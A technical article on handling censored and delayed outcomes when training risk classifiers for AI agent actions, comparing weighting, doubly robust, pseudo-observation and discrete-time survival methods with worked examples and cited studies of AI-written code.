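Suppose all 1,000 changes have full 90-day records. By day 30, 100 have caused harm, and developers then revert 300 of the remaining 900. Of the 600 changes left in place, 60 cause harm by day 90. The actual 90-day risk is 160/1,000, or 16%. An analyst who treats the reverts as censoring sets G to 600/900 and gives later outcomes a weight of 1.5. The estimated risk is then (100 + 60 × 1.5) / 1,000, or 19%.

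The 19% would be the risk without reverts only if developers had chosen which 300 changes to revert without regard to danger. They probably reverted the ones that looked bad. If half of the 300 would have caused harm, the risk without reverts would be 310/1,000, or 31%. So 19% may be wrong for both questions.

Survival analysts do often treat competing events as censoring when they estimate the rate of an event among cases still at risk. According to *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data*, this is valid, but that rate alone does not determine the probability of the event by a given time. In the example, 60 of the 600 changes still in place caused harm after day 30. That 10% is correct for those 600 changes, but the weighted calculation applies it to 900. According to *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting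 and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, a competing event can act as independent censoring when estimating such rates, but this does not justify a "what if" interpretation.

The actual risk of 16% is relevant to a guardrail if developers will keep reverting bad changes after deployment as they do now. If the guardrail is supposed to replace their checks, the risk without reverts matters more, and estimating it requires knowing why developers reverted each change.

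When some records are also censored, a change reverted at time r gets the label 0 and the weight 1/G(r|x), because its label became known at r. The weight for day 90 would count it too heavily. For calculating G, a revert ends the record, just as a defect does.

### Combining weights with predicted outcomes

Augmented weighting, also called doubly robust weighting, uses a second model to reduce the effect of errors in G. The second model predicts the remaining risk of an action that has no recorded harm when its record ends. Plain weighting gives such an action no weight, so it does not use this information.

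In the example of 1,000 changes, 900 were clean on day 30, and observation continued for 450 of them. Let q be the predicted remaining risk. The method first assigns q to all 900 changes. For the 450 that stayed under observation, the actual label y later becomes known, so the prediction error y − q is also known. The method weights these errors by 1/G and adds them:

Estimated number of harms = 100 + 900q + (50 − 450q) / G

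The 100 are the early harms, and the 50 are the observed late harms. The correct values are q = 1/9 and G = 0.5. If q is correct, the errors add up to zero, so an error in G has no effect. The weighted errors also exactly offset any error in q if G is correct.

| | q correct (1/9) | q too high (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| G correct (0.5) | 20% | 20% |
| G too high (0.6) | 20% | 21.3% |

When q = 0.2 and G = 0.6 are both wrong, the combined estimate is off by 1.3 points. Using only q would give 24%, an error of 4 points. Using only G and weighting only the harms would give 18.3%, an error of 1.7 points.

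The general version repeats this correction at every time when observation can end. *Distribution-Free Selection* shows that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small. The method also solves the problem of the operator's and customers' repositories. If the outcome model correctly predicts a remaining risk of 1/9 for each, both estimates are 20%, even with the pooled G of 0.6.

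Augmented weighting still requires conditionally independent censoring and positivity. If developers stop monitoring because of an unrecorded suspicion, the censoring and outcome models are both wrong, and the error can't be detected from the data. For the version released 30 days ago, there are no later labels to correct q, so the estimate is extrapolated entirely from the outcome model.

Training a classifier this way also takes some care because many classifiers accept only the values 0 and 1. With correct models, a harmless change that stayed under observation gets the value 1/9 − (1/9)/0.5, or −0.11, and a late harm gets 1.89. Software that minimizes squared error can usually handle such values. *Distribution-Free Selection* warns that estimates can also fall below zero. Voinot and colleagues note that the calculations can be demanding because they involve several models.

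### Censoring errors in code written by AI agents

AI agents now write prediction code, and some make the mistakes described above. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 15 medical prediction tasks, seven of them in survival analysis. The agents chose their own methods and had up to 12 hours per attempt. A review of the code found censoring errors in eight of the 79 valid survival submissions. Three were from Codex and five were from Autoresearch, which runs Codex with instructions to test one change at a time. These two agents had the highest average scores in the benchmark.

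The errors were in individual models whose predictions the agents averaged with others. The same mistakes would have these effects in the earlier examples:

| Error | Submissions | Estimated risk in the earlier examples (true risk 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Censored cases counted as events | 3 | 60% |
| Censored cases counted as survivors | 2 | 15% |
| Weights given to cases but not to controls | 1 | 33.3% |
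| G ignores the feature that determines censoring | 2 | 16.7% and 33.3% for two equally risky kinds |

Weighting cases but not controls is worse than using no weights. In the example of 1,000 changes, the observed harms are weighted to count as 200, but the harmless changes still count as 400, so the estimate is 200/600, or 33.3%. Dropping the undetermined changes and using no weights gives 27.3%.

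The two submissions with the wrong G used an American health survey that examined people between 2011 and 2016 and tracked deaths among them through 2019. The survey cycle, meaning the years in which a person was examined, determined how long that person could be followed. Autoresearch estimated G from one Kaplan–Meier curve for all cycles, and the predicted survival in some cycles fell to between 10% and 30%. Positivity had probably failed as well. Nobody examined in 2015 or 2016 could have a six-year record, so the only known six-year labels from those years were deaths. The pooled curve does not show this because it stays above zero while people from earlier cycles are still under observation.

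All eight submissions scored higher than the benchmark's simple baseline model for their task. The score measured only how well each submission ranked patients, and the models with the errors made up only part of each submission, from about 1.5% to about 71% of the total weight.

A calibration check can also miss such errors. The submission that weighted only the cases overestimated deaths from breast cancer at later times. Yet Autoresearch's three submissions for predicting these deaths had an average calibration error of 0.005, slightly better than the baseline's 0.007. The benchmark measured calibration at three times, the last being when three quarters of the observed deaths had occurred. Few records had probably ended by then, so most weights would still have been close to 1.

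## What do pseudo-observations and survival models do with the unfinished cases?

Weighting gives undetermined cases zero weight and gives similar actions with known outcomes more weight to make up for them. Pseudo-observations keep the undetermined cases in the training data and replace every label, known or not, with a number. Discrete-time survival models divide the 90 days into intervals and learn from each action for as long as it was observed.

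### A number in place of each label

The pseudo-observation of an action is the amount that the action adds to the estimated number of harms. Let F̂(τ) be the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk at the horizon from all n actions, and F̂₋ᵢ(τ) the same estimate without action i. The pseudo-observation is

θᵢ = n × F̂(τ) − (n − 1) × F̂₋ᵢ(τ)

If every label is known, F̂(τ) is the share of harmful actions, and the formula returns each action's label. John Tukey defined such values in 1958, and statisticians call their average the jackknife estimate, as *A Targeted Learning Framework for Estimating Restricted Mean Survival Time Difference* (2026) explains. Andersen, Klein and Rosthøj extended the use of these values to censored data in 2003.

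In the example of 1,000 changes, the Kaplan–Meier risk is 20%, so n × F̂(τ) is 200. Without one of the undetermined changes, 899 of 999 changes are clean on day 30, and eight ninths of those stay clean until day 90. The estimated number of harms is then 999 − 899 × 8/9, or 199.89, so the pseudo-observation of that change is 0.11. The other values follow in the same way:

| What the record holds | Changes | Estimated harms without one of them | Pseudo-observation | Sum |
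|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by day 30 | 100 | 199.00 | 1 | 100 |
| Harm between day 30 and day 90 | 50 | 198.11 | 1.89 | 94.5 |
| No harm by day 90 | 400 | 200.11 | −0.11 | −44.5 |
| Undetermined | 450 | 199.89 | 0.11 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 200 |

The values average 20%, the true risk. An undetermined change gets exactly 1/9, which is the remaining risk after 30 clean days.

A late harm has a value of 1.89 rather than 1 because it affects the estimate in two ways. It counts once for itself, and it raises the estimated remaining risk of the 450 undetermined changes from 49/449 to 50/450, which adds another 0.89 harms. A harmless change lowers that risk, so its value is slightly negative.

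The splitting method described earlier also gives each undetermined change a value of 1/9, but it leaves the finished cases at 0 and 1. That difference matters when actions have different features. Splitting left kinds A and B in the wrong order, but pseudo-observations average 20.0% for A and 24.0% for B, which is correct.

To see why, let q be the pooled remaining risk and y the eventual label of a change that stayed under observation after day 30. In a large sample, its pseudo-observation is close to

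q + (y − q) / G

An undetermined change has the value q. Suppose one kind of change has a true remaining risk of r. A share G of its clean changes stay under observation, with an average value of q + (r − q)/G, and the rest have the value q. The overall average is q + (r − q), which is r. So the finished cases of each kind cancel the error from using the pooled q for its undetermined ones, as long as G is the same for every kind.

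The same expression and the same values, 1.89 and −0.11, appeared in augmented weighting. Sandqvist (2024) points out in *A doubly robust learner for regression and inference with right-censored outcomes* that a fast version of pseudo-observations is identical to a doubly robust transformation of the outcome, and that earlier work had apparently overlooked this.

### Training on values outside 0 and 1

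After computing the pseudo-observations, the analyst uses them as the outcome in an ordinary regression, with one row per action and no weights. The method needs regression software because a pseudo-observation can have a value such as 1.89, which a classifier that accepts only 0 and 1 cannot use.

Squared error is a safe choice of loss. For a group of actions with the same x, the prediction p that minimizes the sum of (θᵢ − p)² is the average of the θᵢ, which is 0.2 in the example. The log loss is risky with flexible models. For a late harm it becomes

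−1.89 ln p + 0.89 ln(1 − p)

This loss is −1.8 at p = 0.9, −4.1 at p = 0.99 and −6.1 at p = 0.999, and it falls without limit as p approaches 1. A neural network or a deep tree that can single out one late harm can therefore keep lowering its loss by pushing that prediction toward 1. For a harmless change, the loss falls without limit as p approaches 0.

A logistic regression with few features does not have this problem, because it cannot fit each action separately. Its coefficients are set so that the differences θᵢ − p, multiplied by each feature, sum to zero over all actions. As *Bayesian generalized method of moments applied to pseudo-observations in survival analysis* (2024) explains, Andersen and colleagues proposed equations of this type, which specify only moments of the outcome, such as its mean, and not its full distribution. The mean of the pseudo-observations can still be a probability,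 even though no yes-or-no outcome could have a value of 1.89.

A smaller drawback of squared error is that it allows predictions below 0 or above 1. For example, a tree predicts −0.11 for a final group that happens to contain only harmless changes. The analyst can cut predictions off at 0 and 1, or use squared error to train a network whose last step turns any number into a probability.

### When the values are valid

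The main condition, as the calculation with q and r shows, is that the end of observation does not depend on the features. Bouaziz (2021), in *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring*, states it as C being independent of T and the features together. Under that condition, the expected pseudo-observation of an action with features x approaches its true risk as the data grow. Graw and colleagues gave an argument for this in 2009, and Overgaard, Parner and Pedersen worked out the large-sample theory in 2017. The condition is stricter than conditionally independent censoring, which lets C depend on x, and Piller and colleagues warn that the stricter condition may not hold in practice.

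When changes in the operator's and customers' repositories had the same 20% risk, pooled weights gave 16.7% for the operator and 33.3% for customers. Pseudo-observations from one pooled curve give 20% for each, because the pooled q happens to be right for both. In a second case, customers' changes are more dangerous later on, so 200 of the 900 that are clean on day 30 cause harm by day 90, instead of 100. The operator still watches all of its own changes for 90 days and a random 20% of the customers'.

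| | Own repositories | Customers' repositories |
|---|---|---|
| True 90-day risk | 20% | 30% |
| Weighting, one G for all | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Pseudo-observations, one curve for all | 18.9% | 24.4% |
| Pseudo-observations, one curve per group | 20% | 30% |

Pooling pulls the two groups' pseudo-observation estimates toward each other and here understates the risk of the more dangerous group. Computing the pseudo-observations separately within each group solves this. Andersen and Pohar Perme suggested this in 2010. With many features, the groups become too small. The analyst can then replace the Kaplan–Meier risk with a weighted estimate, the sum of 1/G(T|x) over the observed harms, divided by n, where a regression model estimates G. Leaving out one action at a time gives pseudo-observations as before. Binder and colleagues proposed a version of this method in 2014.

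Overgaard tested the grouped version on simulated samples of 1,000 cases, with event-free time up to a fixed limit as the outcome. One of three features affected censoring. The analysis divided that feature into one, two, four or eight ranges and estimated G within each. With eight ranges, pseudo-observations and both kinds of weighting gave coefficients close to those from uncensored data. With one or two ranges, pseudo-observations came closest.

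Pseudo-observations do not solve the problem of the agent version released 30 days ago. A pooled curve gives each of the new version's 450 undetermined changes the old version's remaining risk of 1/9, so the 20% estimate is again an extrapolation. A separate curve for the new version stops at day 30, so it cannot estimate the risk after that.

### Precision and computing cost

Overgaard also compared the precision of the methods in a simple case. Two equally large groups had risks of 1/6 and 1/2 at the horizon, and each method estimated the difference. The table gives the variance of the estimates multiplied by the sample size, for samples of 800:

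| When observation ended | Weight the whole record | Weight only the label | Pseudo-observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| For half the cases, early (at 20% of the horizon) | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| For half the cases, late (at 80%) | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| At a constant rate | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.46 |

Pseudo-observations were the most precise, or tied for most precise, in all three. With censoring at a constant rate, a classifier that weights the whole record would need about 11% more data for the same precision. But Overgaard gives an example in which weighting the whole record estimates the lower group's risk more precisely, so no method is always the most precise. If the features are a few categories and the analyst estimates G separately for each combination, all three methods have the same large-sample precision and often give identical estimates.

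Taken literally, the definition requires n extra Kaplan–Meier curves, one without each action. Bouaziz notes that datasets in machine learning often run to millions of cases, and derives an approximation from a single curve. Let n_j be the number of actions still under observation and harmless just before time t_j, d_j the number that cause harm then, and h_j = n_j/n. For an action without observed harm by the horizon,

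θᵢ ≈ F̂(τ) − (1 − F̂(τ)) × sum of (d_j / n_j) / h_j

The sum runs over all harm times up to the end of the action's observation or the horizon, whichever comes first. An action that causes harm at t_j adds (1 − F̂(τ)) / h_j to this. If the harms in the example occur one at a time, the sum up to day 30 is about 0.111, so an undetermined change gets 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.111, or 0.111 again. The R package survival includes a similar fast method. (An analyst can also save time by noting that actions with the same observed time and status have the same value. The example needs only four calculations.)

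Pseudo-observations are slightly correlated because each one depends on the whole dataset, so the usual standard errors are somewhat inaccurate. Bouaziz reports that the theorists who derived a correction thought it made little difference.

### One row for each interval survived

A discrete-time survival model divides the period up to the horizon into intervals and asks, for each interval an action enters without harm, whether harm comes in that interval. Every action becomes several rows with labels of 0 or 1, and an ordinary classifier learns from the rows, with the interval number as an extra feature. It predicts the interval risk h(j|x), the probability of harm in interval j for an action that has caused none before. The risk at the horizon combines the interval risks:

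F(τ|x) = 1 − product over all intervals j up to τ of (1 − h(j|x))

With two intervals, the 1,000 changes become 1,450 rows:

| Interval | Rows | Rows with label 1 | Interval risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 30 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Days 31 to 90 | 450 | 50 | 11.1% |

The combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.889, or 20%. Each undetermined change contributes only what its record shows, which is a row labeled 0 for the first interval and no row for the second. The interval risks are 20% and 0% for kind A, and 4% and 20.8% for kind B. They combine to the correct risks of 20% for A and 24% for B.

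The rows of one action are not independent in the ordinary sense, because an action has a second row only if it survived the first interval. The method is still valid because the probability of a whole record is a product of interval risks and their complements. For example, a change that is clean for one interval and harmful in the next has probability (1 − h(1|x)) × h(2|x). The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per row, and each term is the negative of that row's log loss. Minimizing the ordinary log loss over the rows therefore fits the censored records directly, as Piller and colleagues show. Analysts still have to keep all rows of an action together when they split data into training and validation sets.

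The model doesn't need an estimate of G, but it does need censoring to be independent of harm given x, so x has to include whatever links the end of observation to later harm. This can be a disadvantage when that link is an alert that goes off after the merge. Weights can use the alert, but a discrete-time model would need it as a feature, and its value isn't known when the guardrail makes its decision.

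The estimated risk depends on where the intervals are cut. The standard set-up gives a record that ends partway through an interval a row labeled 0 for that interval, as if the action had been followed to the interval's end without harm. Suppose the 450 short records ended on day 31 instead of day 30. Each would then get a second row labeled 0, the estimated risk in the second interval would fall to 50/900, and the estimated 90-day risk would be 15%. This is the same error as counting undetermined cases as harmless. Using shorter intervals or placing cut points where many records end limits the error.

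A piecewise exponential model avoids the problem by recording how many days each action spent in each interval, so a record that ends on day 31 contributes one day to the second interval rather than 60. It then fits a Poisson regression, a model for counts, to the number of harms per day at risk. Survival stacking, another variant, creates rows only at the times when some action caused harm, with one row for every action still under observation at that time. Without features, the product formula then gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

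Short intervals also add rows, and daily intervals turn the 1,000 changes into roughly 54,000. Piller and colleagues ran an experiment that used every observed event time as a cut point. A random forest trained on the expanded rows took 1,540 minutes on average, compared with 180 for a random survival forest. They cite Kvamme and Borgan's finding that a few well-chosen cut points can be enough.

For a new agent version, the model extrapolates to the later intervals from other versions, and the result depends on the classifier. If 5% of the new version's changes cause harm by day 30, a logistic regression that gives the version the same effect on the odds in both intervals predicts a 90-day risk of 10.3%. A tree that separates the versions only in the first interval predicts 15.6%.

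### How the methods compare on real data

No large comparison covers every method. Piller and colleagues tested discrete-time and piecewise exponential models on nine prediction tasks, two of them synthetic, but did not test weighting or pseudo-observations. The discrete-time and piecewise exponential models performed about as well as models built for survival data in both ranking and Brier score, though results depended on the algorithm. XGBoost did better with either approach than with its built-in Cox model, which often crashed. The researchers scored each crash as if the model had predicted the plain Kaplan–Meier curve. A random forest on discrete-time rows did worse than a random survival forest on many tasks.

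The evidence on weighted classifiers against survival models concerns precision. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* simulated event times for which both a parametric survival model and a logistic regression had the correct form, so neither was at a disadvantage. For one type of patient, with a 35.2% chance of being event-free at the horizon, the standard errors in samples of 1,000 were:

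| Undetermined cases | Survival model | Weighted logistic regression | Data needed by weighting for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 times as much |
| 25% | 2.4 points | 3.2 points | 1.7 times as much |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 4.4 points | 2.6 times as much |

The last column is calculated from the ratio of the squared standard errors. In German records of 9,707 kidney transplants, the gap was smaller. At four years, when 54% of the outcomes were undetermined, a typical patient's predicted survival had a standard error of 0.64 points with a Cox model and 0.78 with weighted logistic regression. Weighting would therefore need about 1.5 times as much data to be as precise.

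The paper attributes the gap to the loss of exact event times, but that is only part of the explanation. For a single group of similar actions, the weighted share of harms equals the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses all the event times. The survival model gains precision because it also assumes a shape for how risk changes over time, so early events help estimate later risk. The simulated data had exactly that shape. If harm from AI actions followed another pattern, such as a jump at the end of each quarter, the same assumption could bias the model's estimates.

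The simulation also included weighted gradient boosting, which needed far more data than either of the other models. When half the cases were undetermined, its average prediction for another type of patient, whose true survival probability was 24.8%, was 34.1% with 200 cases and 26.9% with 1,000. With 5,000 cases the bias nearly disappeared. The average Brier scores of the three methods were almost the same throughout, so an analyst who looked only at those would have missed the bias.

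### Pretrained models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of tables. Given labeled rows and new, unlabeled ones, it predicts the missing labels without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) applied two such models, the classifiers MITRA and TabPFN-2.5, to 54 survival datasets with a median size of 482 cases.

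They tried both discrete-time rows and a "cumulative failure" version, which has one row for each action and time point, labelled by whether the event has happened by then. An action still event-free at time t gets weight 1, one with an earlier event at T gets G(t|x)/G(T|x), and one whose status at t is unknown gets 0. These are the usual IPCW weights multiplied by G(t|x), so none can exceed 1. In the example of 1,000 changes at day 90, early harms get weight 0.5, and late harms and harmless changes get weight 1. The weighted harms are then 50 + 50 = 100 out of a total weight of 500, or 20%. With these weights, kinds of action that are rarely followed to the horizon count for less in the overall fit, instead of dominating it through a few huge weights.

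| Model | C-index (higher is better) | Integrated Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MITRA, cumulative failure | 0.699 | 0.152 |
| MITRA, discrete-time | 0.684 | 0.158 |
| TabPFN, discrete-time | 0.675 | 0.156 |
| XGBoost, discrete-time | 0.691 | 0.160 |
| Cox model | 0.695 | 0.158 |
| Random survival forest | 0.692 | 0.162 |

The differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 0.016 for the C-index and 0.007 for the Brier score. The median improvement in ranking over the best classical model was largest for datasets with fewer than 200 training cases and close to zero above 700. On these small datasets, the Brier score was usually worse than the best classical model's. Logs of AI actions will often have far more than 700 records, so these results give little reason to expect a better ranking there. But they suggest that someone with a few hundred records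 can get a reasonable model quickly. MITRA produced its predictions for all 54 datasets in about three minutes on one graphics processor, before recalibration.

For the cumulative version, Kim and colleagues used the weights to train XGBoost, but with MITRA and TabPFN they used them only to recalibrate the predictions afterward. Those two networks received the known labels unweighted, which amounts to dropping the undetermined cases. Recalibration can correct the general level of risk at a given horizon but not a reversed order, such as that of kinds A and B. The averages do not show this weakness. Discrete-time rows avoid it because they need no weights.

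Kim and colleagues replaced the correct weights with a rule that gives every known label a weight of 1. XGBoost's C-index hardly changed (from 0.688 to 0.690), but all three models had better Brier scores with the correct weights at every number of intervals tested. This fits the pattern in the health records described earlier.

### When one horizon is reason enough to stay with a classifier

A guardrail that compares the 90-day risk with a fixed limit needs one number per action, which a weighted classifier or a regression on pseudo-observations supplies. Besides the wider choice of software, *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* lists two advantages of staying with classification: a probability at one date is easy to explain, and the method suits records without exact dates. For example, a team that checks its agent's changes for defects only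 once, at 90 days, has no event times to use in a survival model.

These advantages matter most when few cases are undetermined and the data are plentiful, because losing some precision then does little harm. When half the cases are undetermined and there are only a thousand records, a survival model is worth the extra work. The discrete-time network in Loh's study of childhood diagnoses stayed well calibrated even on shortened records.

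A survival model is also the better choice if the operator needs more than one horizon. Separate classifiers for 30 and 90 days can give a change a higher risk at 30 days than at 90, which cannot happen when both are computed from the same interval risks. The interval risks also give the remaining risk for a change that has been clean for a month, which an operator could use to decide which changes to keep watching. A classifier trained only on 90-day labels would have to be retrained for each age.

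## When is the plain classifier safe without any correction?

A plain classifier trains on labels of 0 and 1 with no weights. Its risk estimates are correct if every record runs to the horizon, or if the analyst chooses the training actions by date alone. They are nearly correct if few records end before the horizon. An operator who needs only a ranking can use the plain classifier even under heavy censoring, provided that all kinds of action are observed for equally long and cause harm equally fast.

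### Every record runs to the horizon

If observation of every action lasts at least τ, then G(τ|x) is 1 for every x and there are no undetermined cases to mislabel, drop or make up for. To check this, the analyst finds the shortest observation time among actions with no recorded harm, which has to be at least τ. (A dataset passes the same check if somebody has already deleted the short records, so it is worth asking how the data were prepared.)

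Researchers who run their own tests can meet the condition by design. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent could wait or take a reward of 1, which ended the episode and counted as a failure. Agents that waited through all 20 steps received 2. Of the 84,540 episodes run with eight language models, 14,025 ended in an early claim.

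In survival analysis, episodes without a claim are censored at step 20. A classifier that predicts failure within 20 steps can use them without correction because their label is known to be 0. Only 15 episodes were invalid, too few to change the overall failure rate by even 0.02 percentage points. Agents could question themselves before choosing without using up steps, so those that deliberated at length had as many steps as the others. If each run had stopped after a fixed amount of text, the wordier agents would have had shorter records, and some labels would have been unknown.

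### Choosing actions by date

Logs from real use nearly always contain recent actions with short records. The analyst can remove them by keeping only actions taken at least τ before extraction, which have complete potential follow-up. In the example of 1,000 changes, this leaves the 500 with 90-day records. Of these, 100 caused harm, so the estimate is the correct 20%.

The rule works because it depends on C and not on T. Among the actions it keeps, the share that causes harm by τ is P(T ≤ τ | C ≥ τ, x), which equals F(τ|x) under conditionally independent censoring. Kvamme and Borgan use the same rule to score predictions, removing each case from the evaluation once its censoring time has passed.

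Adding back the early harms from recent actions biases the selection, even though their labels are certain. It gives 150/550, or 27.3%. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in data from the advertising company Criteo, where the task was to predict whether a person who saw an advertisement would convert (for example, buy something) within 12 days. Each model had 25 days of training data, so about half of the views were less than 12 days old. The simpler models trained only on "fully mature" observations, but a recent view counted as mature if the person had already converted. The true conversion rate was 4.93%. A random forest trained this way overestimated it by about 3.8 percentage points, and a plain neural network was off by 3.4 points.

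The formula for dropping undetermined cases predicts an error of this size. If views came at a steady rate, 13/25 of them, or 52%, were old enough for a full record. With the delays the paper reports, about 87% of conversions would already have happened. Dropping the undetermined cases then multiplies the odds of conversion by 0.87/0.52, or 1.7, which raises a rate of 4.93% to 8.0%, an overestimate of 3.1 points.

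The analyst can check a selection by date by confirming that no training record, harmful or harmless, comes from an action taken less than τ before extraction. This selection deals only with administrative censoring, so older records that ended early for other reasons still need attention. It also removes new kinds of action completely, so a version released 30 days ago has no training records. The analyst can see that the count is zero, whereas keeping only the version's early harms would give it a predicted risk of 100%.

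### Harm that reaches the data late

A harm may take time to appear in the data. For example, a customer might notice a fault on day 80 and report it two weeks later, and somebody might link the report to the agent's change a week after that. If the data were extracted on day 90, the change would be wrongly labelled harmless.

Adding the longest usual reporting delay to the waiting time fixes this. With a 90-day horizon and reports that can take 30 days, the analyst keeps only changes at least 120 days old, but still counts only harm that occurred by day 90. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 changes, the harm between day 30 and day 90 occurs at a steady rate and every report takes exactly 30 days. The record of a 90-day-old change then includes only the harm that occurred by day 60, so the estimated risk is 15% instead of 20%.

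How much delay to add depends on the definition of harm. If T is the day developers trace a defect to the change, T already includes the time between the fault and the tracing, so the added delay only has to cover the time from tracing to entry in the dataset. An analyst can measure that time by extracting the same set of old actions twice, a month apart. If the second extraction contains new harms dated before the horizon, the waiting time was too short.

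### Few records end before the horizon

When only a few records are short, the analyst can bound the error of both shortcuts. Counting undetermined cases as harmless gives a predicted risk equal to the integral of G(u|x) over the harm times up to τ. G never increases, so every value in that integral lies between G(τ|x) and 1. Therefore

G(τ|x) × F(τ|x) ≤ predicted risk ≤ F(τ|x)

and the shortcut understates the risk by at most the fraction 1 − G(τ|x). Dropping the undetermined cases multiplies the true odds by m(x)/G(τ|x), where m(x) is the chance that a harmful action gets its label. Since m(x) also lies between G(τ|x) and 1,

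true odds ≤ predicted odds ≤ true odds / G(τ|x)

| Share still under observation at the horizon, G(τ\|x) | Counted as harmless: risk too low by at most | Dropped: odds too high by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% |

The two shortcuts cannot both reach their largest error for the same kind of action. If all harm comes before any record ends, m(x) is 1, so counting undetermined cases as harmless is exactly right and dropping them causes the largest error. If all harm comes just before the horizon, m(x) equals G(τ|x) and the reverse is true. An analyst who knows that defects usually surface within days can use that to choose between the shortcuts.

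Training the classifier both ways is also a useful check. If censoring is conditionally independent, the true risk lies between the two predictions, apart from estimation error. In the example of 1,000 changes, the range is 15% to 27.3%, which is too wide to be very useful. With G at 0.95, a guardrail with a 5% threshold can misclassify only changes whose true risk is between 4.76% and 5.26%.

These errors are relative and do not shrink when harm is rare. With G at 0.95, counting undetermined cases as harmless can turn a risk of 20% into 19%, and a risk of 0.1% into 0.095%. Even the second error can matter, because a guardrail against rare and severe harm would also have a much lower threshold.

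Rare harm also makes the estimate more sensitive to dependent censoring. Suppose 500 of 10,000 changes have undetermined outcomes, and 95 of the other 9,500, or 1%, caused harm. If the 500 go on to cause harm at the same rate, they add five harms and the risk is 1%. If they add 105 instead, because observation tended to stop when harm was near, the true risk is 2%, twice the estimate. The same 100 extra harms would raise a 20% risk only to 21%.

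The bounds apply separately to each x, so a high average G(90) is not enough. If a new version made 5% of all changes and the older versions' records are complete, G(90) averages 0.95 but is zero for the new version. The analyst should compute G for each version, customer and logging system.

In advertising data, the problem fades as the waiting period gets shorter. Yasui and colleagues tested a correction for late conversions on three campaigns, which counted conversions within one, three or seven days. Each had 13 days of training data. If clicks came at a steady rate, about 8% of them had unsettled labels in the one-day campaign and 54% in the seven-day campaign. The correction improved predictions in all three campaigns, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the seven-day one, so a small benefit in the other two is possible. Tejera Vicente and colleagues also had data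 from two customers of a marketing company, where conversions took at most about a day. Fewer than 1% of the training records were too recent to have complete labels, and the overestimate seen in the Criteo data largely disappeared.

Shortening the horizon also reduces the number of records that are too short, but the classifier then predicts risk over a shorter period. In the example of 1,000 changes, every record covers 30 days, so a plain classifier correctly predicts a 30-day risk of 10% without correction. An operator can't learn from that figure that the 90-day risk is 20%. A shorter horizon can also reverse which kind of change looks riskier. By day 30, changes of kind A have caused harm in 20% of cases and kind B in 4%, yet B is riskier over 90 days. Tejera Vicente and colleagues also had to shorten the horizon, cutting Criteo's usual 30-day window to 12 days. The dataset covered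 only 30 days, so the usual window would have left almost no complete records.

### Only the ranking matters

An operator who sends the riskiest tenth of changes to a human reviewer only needs them ranked correctly by risk. A plain classifier can do this, even with many short records, if the censoring survival function G and the timing of harm among actions that cause harm by τ are both the same for every x. Then m and G(τ) are constants, so neither shortcut affects the ranking.

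The analyst can check both requirements with existing data. For timing, the analyst takes old actions with complete potential follow-up and computes, for each kind, the share of 90-day harm that came by day 30. This share is 100% for kind A and about 17% for kind B, so the plain ranking is unsafe. For G, the analyst compares how long records of each kind last. Under administrative censoring, this means checking whether some kinds of action are more recent than others. This requirement often fails in logs of AI agents, because new versions have short records and old versions have long ones.

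The Criteo results suggest that these requirements can hold approximately. The models trained on too many converters still ranked views about as well as the other neural networks. Tejera Vicente and colleagues then shifted all of the plain network's log-odds by one constant, which is the right correction if m/G(τ) is the same for every x. The log loss fell from 0.1362 to 0.1216, almost the same as the 0.1215 of their own, more elaborate method. But they chose the constant using the final labels of the last training day, which would not be available in time in practice. The one-year results of Reps and colleagues fit the same pattern, since AUROC was similar for most outcomes however they treated short records.

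### Do studies of AI-written code meet the conditions?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues chose changes by merge date, so their 30-day labels need no correction for administrative censoring. When they applied the same cut-off to both groups, 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%) had a verified fix. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was also higher for agent changes (4.5%) than for human changes (2.6%). The labels exclude any fix that took more than 30 days.

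The rate for their larger group of 4,505 agent changes is less reliable. Complete follow-up has to cover every source of harmful labels, and the researchers looked for fixes among both agent and human changes. Their human data stop on 28 June 2025, a month before the agent data, so a human fix merged in July would be missing. By the paper's counts, 2,493 of the 4,505 changes had less than 30 days of human data after the merge, so the reported rate of 4.5% is probably somewhat low. The 27.4% share of fixes written by humans is probably low for the same reason.

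Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also verified the fixes, using human annotators and a language model. Of the 4,505 changes, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, shows what can go wrong without verification. In the seven days after an AI-labeled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a change adding a new feature, which defects should not cause. The people who wrote AI-labeled changes were busier in general, so a later fix was weak evidence of harm, even with complete records.

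Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days each and counted reverts. Every change in the analysis had a full window, so administrative censoring is not a problem. Some records were missing for another reason, because their repositories had been deleted or legally blocked. The missing changes include both reverted and unreverted ones, so this loss causes bias only if it is related to reverts. The paper's counts make it possible to work out how many merged changes are missing from each group, and what the revert rate would be if none or all of them had been reverted:

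| | Merged changes | Missing | Observed revert rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 18,004 | 248 (1.4%) | 6.1% | 6.0% to 7.4% |
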